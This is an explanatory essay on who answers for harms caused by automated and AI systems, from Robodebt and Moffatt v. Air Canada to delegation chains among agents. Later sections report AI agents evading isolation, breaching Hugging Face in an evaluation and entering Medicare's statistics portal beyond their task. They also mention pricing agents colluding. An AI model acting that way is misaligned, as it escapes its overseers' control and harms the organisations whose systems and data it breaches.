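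This case shows little sign of Matthias's gap. People wrote the rules that made the software's repeated reclassification of Herzberg fatal, and they could have foreseen that someone would cross the road in the wrong place. That holds even if nobody could have predicted the reclassification itself. The car also failed the tracking condition, because its makers had every reason to want it to brake for a pedestrian wherever she crossed.

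The operator only partly fits the description of a moral crumple zone, though she is often cited as an example. She had a real chance to prevent the death and a clear duty to watch the road. But Uber had her watch for hours while almost nothing happened, the sort of job that Bainbridge's research had warned about in 1983. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must find out whether drivers are able and motivated, in practice, to do what the system expects of them. By that standard, Uber's managers share responsibility for her inattention. She deserved some blame, but she was the only person who received a criminal penalty.

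### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report.

Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only their income for the year. Robodebt divided that income by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. For example, a woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job, claim benefits and correctly report that she earns nothing. Her income for the year would be A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight, so Robodebt would wrongly calculate that she had failed to report A$500 in every fortnight in which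 she claimed benefits. Unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips that were several years old, the government might demand money she did not owe.

The scheme fails the tracking test in the same way as the program that looked for snow. A second woman who really had earned A$500 every fortnight and hidden it would have the same average. The calculation would give the same result for both women, so its result did not depend on whether anybody owed money.

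This was not a responsibility gap. The software did not learn, and anyone who understood the averaging could predict its errors. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averaging this way would not be consistent with the law. The Commission found that the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet should have asked why his department no longer said new legislation was necessary, a finding he rejects. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time.

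It was partly a problem of many hands, because two departments, several ministers and many lawyers took part. The Commission established much of what each had known and done, which supports the view that more information can solve this problem. But the Commission needed strong legal powers to do this, and its report came out more than three years after the government stopped relying on averaging.

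The scheme lasted as long as it did because it was also an accountability sink. The early letters sent people to a website and left out the specialist helpline's number. Members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled repeatedly that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings in the individual cases without appealing, and kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not know that people like them were winning.

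At first the government blamed the recipients, treating them as people who had taken money dishonestly. They had even less control over the system than the operators Elish describes as a moral crumple zone, though her term doesn't apply to them because they did not operate it. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Recipients also paid before the government did. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this and had to give it back. It added A$112 million in the settlement, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

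The officials who ran the scheme faced much smaller consequences. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct, but could not penalise those who had left. The compensation came from public funds, which the recipients also contribute to through their taxes.

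## Who answers for a message that an AI wrote, changed or sent?

A government that sends someone a false debt notice has made a false statement, even if software calculated the amount. Responsibility for ordinary messages can be harder to judge, because an AI system may have contributed anything from one word to the whole text, and the sender may not have read it.

### Four ways to make a promise

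Hancock and colleagues use "magnitude" to mean how much an AI system changes a message. They compare the sender to a principal, who gives an agent some authority to act for her.

Suppose a customer asks a self-employed plumber whether she can finish his bathroom by Friday. She could tap a suggested reply, "Yes, I can!" She could write "I should finish by Friday" and let a writing tool change "should" to "will". An AI system could draft a full quotation, with prices, dates and a guarantee, for her to approve. Or her assistant agent could answer the customer while she is working on another job.

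| Message | Who asserted the content | Who could have checked it | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested reply | The plumber, by choosing it | The plumber, at a glance | The customer |
| Rewritten message | The plumber, if she saw the new wording | The plumber, by comparing the two versions | The customer |
| Full draft, approved | The plumber, by approving it | The plumber, if she had time to check every price and date | The customer, and the plumber for anything she did not look up |
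| Sent without approval | The plumber, by letting the agent write for her | The plumber, but only by testing the agent beforehand or reading its messages afterwards | The customer |

The size of an AI's change is a poor guide to who should answer for a message, since changing a single word turned an estimate into a promise. The customer has never seen the plumber's diary, so he could not have checked any of the four messages, and that is a good reason to hold her to all of them. The last case is the least comfortable, because she never saw the sentence attributed to her. But she chose to let the agent write for her and got quicker replies as a result, while the customer could not tell which messages she had read.

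### How people divide the blame

Recipients do not always reason this way. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, had 113 students exchange messages with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Some used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, which suggested ready-made replies. Each pair had to agree which five of nine people would get a place in a lifeboat. The partner cooperated in some conversations and followed a script that prevented agreement in the rest. The students then divided responsibility for the outcome in percentages.

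The researchers analysed 98 conversations after excluding some others. When the conversation failed, students using WhatsApp gave their partner 83.5 per cent of the responsibility on average, while those using Allo gave 64 per cent. The students' own share was about the same in both groups, so most of the difference went to the AI. The shares had to add up to 100 per cent, so the AI's average must have been about 16 per cent. A few students pulled that average up, and it was 7.5 per cent with the highest and lowest fifths removed. When the conversation succeeded, the AI's share was not clearly above zero.

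The students excused their partner because of Allo, even though the partner had used none of its suggestions. Hohenstein and Jung call the AI a "moral crumple zone", reversing the term's usual meaning, because here blame shifts from a person to a machine.

The experiment was small, with 24 students in each of the two groups whose conversations failed. Only the Allo users could assign responsibility to an "AI", and some WhatsApp users might also have blamed the software if the questionnaire had offered that option. Allo no longer exists, and its short suggestions were much simpler than the text current models write. People may also treat familiar tools differently. Hancock and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers blamed spelling mistakes on the sender, not on the spellchecker.

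In a more recent paper, *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues ran two studies with 399 participants, who read invented scenarios in which some messages were labelled as written with AI help. Participants judged the sender of a thank-you or an apology to be less warm when the message had the label. The label did not have this effect for boasts and accusations. The researchers explain that people learn less about a sender's character from a message that AI helped to write, so they take an apology as weaker evidence of warmth and an accusation as weaker evidence of coldness.

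These findings concern how people judge one another, and a recipient who judges a sender leniently may be mistaken about who had control. Courts and tribunals have had to decide who should be held responsible.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought flights there and back for about C$1,640 and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023, after months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the difference.

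Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the argument to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

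Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts: the airline owed him a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. Rivers found all five. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but it did not explain why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why a customer should have to check one against the other. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

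The decision has limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and the airline defended itself poorly. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might persuade a tribunal that it had not been negligent. But under Rivers's reasoning, the chatbot's statement would still count as the company's own.

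### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers who file AI-written briefs are in the plumber's third situation, because they approve a full draft and sign it. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, dealt with a brief that contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Most of the quotations were attributed to real cases, so a reader who checked only that the cases existed would have missed the problem.

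The court concluded that the lawyer had used AI for much or all of the brief and had verified nothing. It fined her $2,500, partly for her evasive answers. At first she did not mention AI and blamed the false quotations on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the free databases she named and found none of the quotations.

Courts often don't need to establish whether AI was involved. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that another federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each for more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations, without finding that AI had produced them. The court said lawyers must personally read and verify every citation, "however generated". Bloomberg Government's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that a California court took the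 same position and ordered the lawyer who had signed the brief to pay $7,500.

The duty is easy to state because the check is definite. The lawyer opens the case and reads it, and more software is no substitute for doing so. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. He made similar mistakes in two later filings, including his answer to the court's order to explain the first. The judge entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a full hearing, and in October 2026 she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59. The client had relied on him as much as the court had, and was probably less able to check his work.

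In another New York case, the court held that a lawyer could not delegate his duties for papers filed under his name. According to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*, he had let other people use his electronic filing account to submit papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One filing still contained a line offering "a revised and more coherent version of the text".

Lawyers who are responsible for errors in a brief are not always sanctioned for them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but imposed sanctions of $3,000 on only two of them. The third had received the document at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) describes a Brooklyn judge who found a violation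 but imposed no sanction, because the rules limit a penalty to what will deter repetition. Sanctions can also extend beyond the person who signed. *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (Loudon, 2026) reports that a New York appeals court ordered sanctions of $10,500 against both a lawyer and his firm.

Some courts now criticise the recipient as well. According to the ABA Journal, a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations, which were fictional. Moffatt, by contrast, had no duty to check the chatbot's answer against the rest of the website. The difference makes sense because an opposing lawyer, unlike an airline's customer, is trained to check citations and paid to look for weaknesses in the other side's case.

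### Editors and the slant of a story

An editor who publishes an AI-drafted article can check its quotations and dates the way a lawyer checks citations, but she cannot look up whether the article has the right angle or leaves out something important.

In *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) review 209 works on AI and journalism and divide editorial authority into three parts: decision rights (who chooses what to publish), epistemic warrant (whose claims to knowledge people accept) and responsibility (who can be held to account). They argue that language models are separating these parts. A model may suggest the angle, the sources and the headline, and write in the newspaper's own style. Because an editor has usually already reviewed text in that style, a busy journalist may assume that someone has exercised judgement when nobody has. Rejecting or reworking a draft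 can also take more effort than writing one. Journalists remain accountable for the article but have less control over how it is produced, even though no newsroom policy gave the model authority.

Some authority also passes from newsrooms to the companies that supply the AI models. These companies often control the platforms that bring in readers too, and Sorrentino and colleagues think small newsrooms are least able to resist the companies' terms.

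Their review is an interpretation of other people's work, and they accept that a different team might have organised it differently. The review does not measure how often editors defer to a model. They also go too far in suggesting that responsibility becomes intractable when an AI-generated article is subtly biased. It may well be impossible to tell whether the bias came from the model, its training or the journalist's instructions, but a reader with a complaint doesn't need to know that, because the newspaper chose to publish the article and can answer for it.

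Making that answer more than a formality is harder. An editor who has to defend a story's angle should probably have chosen it, for example by settling the central question and main sources before a model drafts anything. Sorrentino and colleagues also examine proposals to involve journalists in designing the tools, but warn that such consultation can be a token exercise that doesn't change who holds power.

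### When the sender could not have known

The plumber, the airline and the lawyers could all have checked what went out in their names, or at least tested the system that wrote it. But Hancock and colleagues point out that an AI system can also work for the receiver, and then the sender may never see what it does. So it may not always be right to hold the sender responsible for a message.

Suppose the traveller writes to the travel company in Polish, asking it to cancel her hotel but keep her flight. The company's software translates this for its staff as a request to cancel both, and an employee cancels both. The traveller sent the message, but she never said what the employee read and couldn't check the translation. The company chose the software and still had her original words, so it should answer for the mistake.

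If she had used her own translation app and sent only the English text, she would have been responsible for the mistake, even if her English was too poor for her to notice it. She would have chosen the app, and the company would have had only the English text to rely on. Whoever brings an AI system into a conversation should be responsible for what it changes, unless the other party saw the change and accepted it. This is a better principle than "the sender owns the message".

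This principle is harder to apply if the traveller's email provider, without telling her, turns on a new feature that rewrites messages after she presses "send". Neither she nor the company chose the feature, and both relied on the provider. It would be unfair to blame her for the altered text, since only the provider had control. But the company may not know anyone else to ask, and only she can say what she meant, so she should correct the mistake once she learns of it. Like Kiener's lorry driver, she would then owe an explanation without deserving blame.

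The Fifth Circuit also treated correcting errors as a separate duty. It accepted that the lawyer in *Fletcher* first learned of the errors from the court, but added that if she had found them sooner, she should have reported them immediately.

### What disclosure settles

Telling recipients about the AI system does not transfer responsibility to them. Both sides in *Moffatt* accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, and the airline still had to pay. But disclosure can affect what it is reasonable to rely on. A notice that the chatbot could not confirm refund rules, with a link to the page that did, might have weakened Moffatt's case. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would probably have weakened it less, because a customer could not tell from it which statements to check.

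The Fifth Circuit once considered requiring anyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea after public comments, many of which argued that lawyers already had a duty to submit accurate information. Certifying that a person had checked the output would have been more useful to a judge than certifying that no AI was used. The court accepts that careful use of AI can help lawyers, so a judge can tell much more about a brief from knowing that the lawyer has read every case it cites than from knowing that she used AI.

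Disclosure can also hurt the sender. A person who admits to using AI for an apology may get less credit for it, if the results of Khadpe and colleagues hold outside invented scenarios. People who wrote every word themselves can also lose trust if readers suspect they used AI. Hancock and colleagues cite research on Airbnb hosts which suggests this happens when some profiles are AI-written. Many senders will therefore have a reason not to disclose AI use when disclosure is voluntary. If recipients blame software for words it did not write, as Hohenstein and Jung's students seem to have done, an AI label on a hostile message might also shield its sender from blame, even if the sender meant every word.

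A more useful disclosure would identify who checked the message and what they checked. The plumber could write that AI drafted the quotation and that she has confirmed the prices but not yet the dates. The customer would then know to ask about Friday before booking the painters. The travel company could have translated its understanding of the traveller's request back into Polish and asked her to confirm it before cancelling anything. She would then have seen that the company was about to cancel her flight, which a label reading "translated by AI" would not have shown her or the employee.

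## Who answers when many agents act together?

A booking can pass through several agents that belong to different companies without any employee handling it. If the last agent buys the wrong ticket, the traveller may never have heard of the company that runs it. She will want to know who let that agent act for her and who owes her an explanation. Engineers have proposed detailed ways to establish who authorised an agent, but deciding who must explain its mistakes is harder.

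### How to build a delegation chain

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a way for a website to check that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted what it is trying to do. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let a calendar service read someone's itinerary from an airline.

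Their method uses digitally signed pieces of data called tokens. One token identifies the traveller and another identifies her assistant agent. She then signs a delegation token, which links the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when. Combined with the advice in Singapore's framework, this gives a chain that people can build in five steps:

1. Someone gives the agent an identity of its own, which websites and other agents can verify. Otherwise an impostor could pose as a hospital's agent and send false claims to an insurer's agent.
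2. Someone ties that identity to a person or an organisation. IMDA also accepts a supervising agent here, but then the supervising agent needs a person or department behind it.
3. The person grants the agent specific powers for a limited time. IMDA's rule of thumb is that she cannot give it more authority than she has herself.
4. An agent that passes on part of the task records what it passed on, to which agent and with what limits.
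5. The person can withdraw her authority, which also ends every grant that depends on it.

The agent's token can also list what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's diagnostic agent that logs in to a telemedicine site with ordinary credentials. The agent can read text but cannot process video, so it misses a specialist's recorded assessment, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat about missing information. If the token had listed this limitation, the site could have prompted a person to review the recording.

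Existing identity systems do not yet support all of this. IMDA notes that they are usually designed around one unique individual, so they work poorly when an agent serves several people with different permissions or creates further agents. South and colleagues acknowledge that if every check goes through an identity provider such as Google or Facebook, that provider can learn which services a person's agents visit. Credentials that users store themselves would reveal less, but fewer websites are ready to accept them.

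### Authority can only shrink

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, says that an agent must pass on only the authority that a sub-task needs. An agent can therefore have less authority than the one above it in the chain, but never more. If someone hijacks an agent, the damage is limited to what its reduced authority allows.

Suppose the traveller lets her assistant agent spend up to $200 on a trip. The assistant keeps $50 back for baggage and lets a booking agent spend up to $150 until midnight. The booking agent's limit is the smallest amount that anyone above it has granted:

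min($200, $150) = $150.

Its deadline is, in the same way, the earliest one in the chain.

The booking agent finds a seat for $180 and tries to pay. The payment service should refuse, because the agent's credential authorizes only $150. A service that checked only the traveller's limit would let the payment through. After the refusal, the booking agent can go back to the assistant, which can raise the grant to $180 without asking the traveller but would have to ask her about a $210 seat.

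| What happens | Why the payment should fail | Who answers if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The booking agent pays $180 at 9 p.m. | Its limit is $150 | The booking company for the attempt, and the payment service for not checking |
| The booking agent pays $140 at 12.10 a.m. | Its authority ended at midnight | The booking company and the payment service, for the same reasons |
| The assistant grants $250 by mistake, and the booking agent pays $230 | The traveller granted only $200 | The assistant's provider for the grant, and the payment service for not checking the whole chain |
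| The traveller cancels at 10 p.m., and the booking agent pays $140 at 11 p.m. | Her withdrawal ended the booking agent's authority too | Whichever company failed to pass on the withdrawal or to check for it |

The traveller should not have to work out which row she is in. In Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, each party is responsible to the one it has a contract with. She has no agreement with the booking company, so she complains to the assistant's provider, which cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a subcontractor. The provider then recovers the money from the booking company under their own agreement. If the $180 payment goes through, the provider has more to complain about than she does, because she had allowed $200. She would have a complaint of her own if the payment left too little for her suitcase.

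The shrinking rule does not prevent an agent from granting the same money twice. The assistant could give $150 to a flight agent and another $150 to a hotel agent. Each grant is below the $200 limit, but together they total $300. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves the money against both a per-transaction limit and a total limit, then issues a single-use credential. After the flight agent reserves $150, the hotel agent can reserve at most $50. The check and the reservation must happen in a single operation, because otherwise two agents asking at the same moment might both find $200 available.

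Withdrawing an agent's access is complicated when the agent has more than one principal. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent line of authorisation remains. If the traveller's husband has separately authorised the same booking agent for his own trip, her cancellation should not end his authorisation. Withdrawal also depends on up-to-date checks. South and colleagues warn that services that accept a delegation token without the full login procedure can save time but lose some assurance that the token is still current. A payment service that checked only the expiry time would keep accepting the traveller's cancelled token until midnight.

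The survey also points out that cryptography can stop a grant from growing as agents pass it on, but an AI model may have made the original grant too broad. If the assistant gives a booking agent access to her whole mailbox when it needs one confirmation email, every later grant can be narrower than the last and still be far too broad. South and colleagues propose having a model translate the user's plain-language wishes into exact permissions, which she then reviews. They acknowledge that she may miss a subtle mistranslation.

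Payment companies are already building parts of such a chain. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of a particular transaction, and returns a receipt. An agent therefore cannot use the user's approval of one flight to buy a different one. Visa has a protocol that lets merchants verify agents, and OpenAI and Stripe have one that standardises the checkout. Other researchers have proposed an addition to Google's protocol that would make each mandate usable for only one payment.

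### Instructions that change on the way

When agents pass instructions down a chain, the purpose of a trip is easier to lose than a spending limit, which can stay unchanged because it is a number in a signed file. Suppose the traveller writes, "Get me home by Sunday evening, because I have an operation on Monday morning." Both agents stay within their authority when her assistant agent asks for "a Sunday flight home" and the booking agent buys a cheap one that leaves at 11 p.m. and lands on Monday.

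If each transfer keeps an instruction intact with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the chance that it survives n transfers is pⁿ. With six transfers that are each 98 per cent faithful, that is

0.98⁶ ≈ 0.89.

About one instruction in nine would arrive altered. With 20 transfers, a third would. To keep 99 per cent of instructions intact over six transfers, each transfer would have to preserve about 99.8 per cent of them.

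The 98 per cent figure is only an illustration, and real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Agents built on the same model may all misread the same ambiguous phrase and all handle a plain one correctly. The formula also leaves out the chance that a later agent corrects a mistake, for example by asking what time the traveller needs to be home.

Tomašev and colleagues doubt that today's agents would question the requests they receive. They borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. AI agents have a wide zone because they generally comply with any request that does not break a safety rule. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that are allowed but ambiguous.

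South and colleagues suggest having the receiving agent restate the request in precise terms. In their example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it understands the request as one for read-only access to the total amounts and vendor names in one set of transactions. Either the user or the project management agent then approves this version. The user's approval is safer, since the project management agent may have introduced a mistake.

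The assistant could also forward the traveller's original words. The booking agent would then see the reason for the deadline, but a company that sells flights would also learn about her operation. The assistant would do better to turn the reason into a limit, "arrive by 8 p.m. on Sunday", which software can check against the timetable. That works only for purposes the assistant recognises as important.

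### The companies behind the agents

A company that deploys an agent may rely on different firms for the model, the platform, the tools and the finished application. IMDA still holds the deployer accountable for the result, so its advice is mostly about what the deployer should get from these suppliers. It says contracts should cover security, performance and data protection, and the deployer should ask for an identity token for each agent and logs of the tools it used. If a supplier cannot provide these, IMDA suggests finding another, building the system in-house or keeping sensitive data away from the agent.

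The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, limits interaction between different vendors' agents. By default, it confines each vendor's agents to that vendor's own product, because suppliers may not have thoroughly tested what their agents do on other platforms. PwC Singapore divides responsibility inside the company. For a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports, developers maintain and monitor the software, a risk team advises on controls, and users check each draft. A named "use case owner" remains accountable for its responsible use, so an investigator knows whom to ask first even if all four parties contributed to a mistake.

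A large customer such as MSD can insist on conditions like these, but a small shop usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. Komaitis and Chowdhury ask who will decide how to divide responsibility along a chain, and what choice ordinary people will have when powerful companies do the negotiating.

### Agents that obey their limits and discriminate together

Checking every agent separately can miss a harm that they cause together. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues prove this with an example from bank lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but the bank has less information about one of them, perhaps because its members have borrowed less. Each agent lowers an applicant's score to allow for uncertainty, then approves every applicant whose adjusted score is above a threshold. The bank checks that each agent treats applicants with equal adjusted scores equally,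 and every agent passes.

Suppose that true scores in both groups are spread evenly between 600 and 700, and the threshold for a loan is 640. An agent deducts 5 points from people with long credit histories, so they need a true score of 645, and 55 per cent of them get a loan. It deducts 25 points from people with short histories, so they need 665, and only 35 per cent get one.

The counterexample would work with a single agent, so it mainly demonstrates that the bank was checking the wrong thing. A gap can also build up across agents even if the bank checks each one for the right thing. Suppose an application must pass an identity agent, a credit agent and a fraud agent in turn. The bank requires each to pass the disadvantaged group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for the other group. Each agent passes 90 per cent of people with long histories and 80 per cent of people with short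 ones. The ratio is 0.80 / 0.90, or 0.89, so all three comply. If the agents' decisions are independent, the shares that get through all three are

0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

The overall ratio is about 0.70, which breaks the rule that every agent obeyed.

No team that runs one of these agents can explain the result by examining its own part. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list this as one way accountability fails in such systems, and they want banks to monitor outcomes for the whole group of agents. They don't expect a bank to rule out every problem in advance. They cite a proof that it is computationally very hard to determine whether a multi-step collective procedure can produce an outcome for which nobody is responsible. The bank therefore needs someone who is responsible for the overall approval rate and has the authority to change any of the three agents.

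That solution is available because all three agents belong to the bank. IMDA describes a case where the agents belong to competitors. Pricing agents at different companies may watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to collude. Each company can answer for its own agent, but none controls the market price that customers object to. An outside body, such as a competition authority, would have to look at the pattern of prices.

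### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) states that the company discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably done it.

OpenAI announced its part on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership on this" (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that calling it a partnership played down what had happened, since Hugging Face had found someone's bots exploiting its security weaknesses.

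A fuller explanation came on 26 August, when OpenAI published its report and METR published an independent one, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Dividing the blame among 700 agents would be hopeless, but it is also unnecessary because all of them were OpenAI's, so Hugging Face could turn to the company as a whole. A traveller whose booking passed through six companies' agents has no single party to turn to unless the companies have agreed on one.

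Fortune (2026) reports that, in another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after the news agency Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company accepted that such incidents call for more openness. In both cases, someone outside OpenAI made the harm public.

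### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and obtained non-public data. Nobody outside OpenAI noticed at the time. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages the government later gave to parliament.

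| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | Nobody |
| 12 August, at the latest | 54 | OpenAI's security team |
| 11 September | 84 | Security staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 17 September | 90 | Advisers to the responsible minister |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |

OpenAI found the breach while searching its old records after the Hugging Face attack. It waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later. The government took another week to inform the prime minister's office, partly because the agency first had to confirm the weakness and rated the impact as low.

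Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had first wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

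That email was not yet accountability by Bovens's definition, which excludes accounts that the actor is free to withhold. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry that they could choose whether to tell the victims. The hearing came closer to accountability, because members of parliament questioned Kwon in public and the chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". But OpenAI still had some control over who would answer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) notes that Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon instead.

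The Australian government also owed an explanation. An aide to the minister suggested bringing in the AI Safety Institute "as we will get asked when they were advised", a small example of officials acting differently because they expect questions. But the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident and said it would make AI companies report such breaches. It published the recommendations but not the review's findings, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

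Better identity tokens would probably not have helped in either case, because an agent shows its token to a service that asks for one, and these agents got past the services' controls. OpenAI's own records connected its agent to the Medicare portal, but nobody checked them for almost two months. Searching them is expensive. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models help review about 50 petabytes of data. According to Information Age, it has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. A duty to keep records therefore achieves little unless someone also has a duty to read them and tell the people affected.

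### Who authorised it, and who was at fault

The traveller who missed her operation might have a perfect record of her booking, with a valid signature at every step and every payment within its limit. The record would show that she authorised the assistant and that the assistant authorised the booking agent, but not whether her instruction was clear enough, whether the assistant should have passed on the deadline or whether the booking agent should have asked about it. It would contain only what each party did, and to find fault, someone has to compare that with what each party should have done.

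A chain of authority also always leads back to the person at the top, who may have had the least chance to prevent the mistake. Signed payment mandates could make this worse for her. A mandate is good evidence that she approved a purchase, but not that her assistant described it fairly when asking for her approval. The airline could produce her signature, and she would have to prove that she had misunderstood what she was signing. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain merely to absorb liability, and a poorly designed mandate could put a customer in that position.

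Approvals further down the chain don't provide someone to blame either. Dykstra observes that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and punished, whereas an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the system's builders have assigned that responsibility. If the booking agent approved the late flight, the traveller learns only which company to ask.

The record still narrows the search. If it includes the messages as well as the permissions, an investigator can find where "by Sunday evening" disappeared, then ask the assistant's maker whether it tested for lost deadlines. Without the record, each company could claim that it passed on exactly what it received.

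Tomašev and colleagues propose settling part of the question of liability in advance. At certain points in a long chain of agents, which they call liability firebreaks, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. Agents have no money of their own, so the company behind the agent would have to bear the liability. If the assistant's provider had accepted it, the traveller could claim from the provider without proving which agent was at fault, and the provider could then try to recover the money from the other companies.

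The provider would presumably charge for taking on that risk, or let its assistant deal only with agents it trusts. If it had the assistant ask the traveller every time instead, the traveller might get so many requests that they approve them unread. A provider that writes its own terms could also try to disclaim the liability. Tomašev and colleagues expect well-verified chains to cost more than unverified ones, and they want everyone to get a minimum level of reliability so that people with less money don't bear more of the risk.

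A firebreak determines who pays and who has to respond to the traveller, but not who deserves blame. She may want only a refund and an apology if she missed an ordinary flight, but if she missed an operation, she may also want to know who failed to pass on the deadline. The provider can tell her only if the other companies kept their agents' messages and have agreed to hand them over.

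## Whom does the law hold to account?

The law can impose duties on companies even if they have not agreed to keep their agents' messages or to answer for one another. It can require a person to take part in a decision, make someone pay for harm no matter who made the decision, or require companies to keep records and explain themselves.

Suppose the traveller, who lives in the EU, asks to pay for a €1,200 trip in twelve monthly instalments. The travel company's service agent buys her credit score from a scoring firm and refuses, because the company turns down everyone who scores below 600. No employee sees the request. Her score is low because the scoring firm has confused her with a woman of the same name who has unpaid debts. By the time she finds another way to pay, the price has risen by €300.

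### Requiring a person to decide

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the traveller's case probably qualifies.

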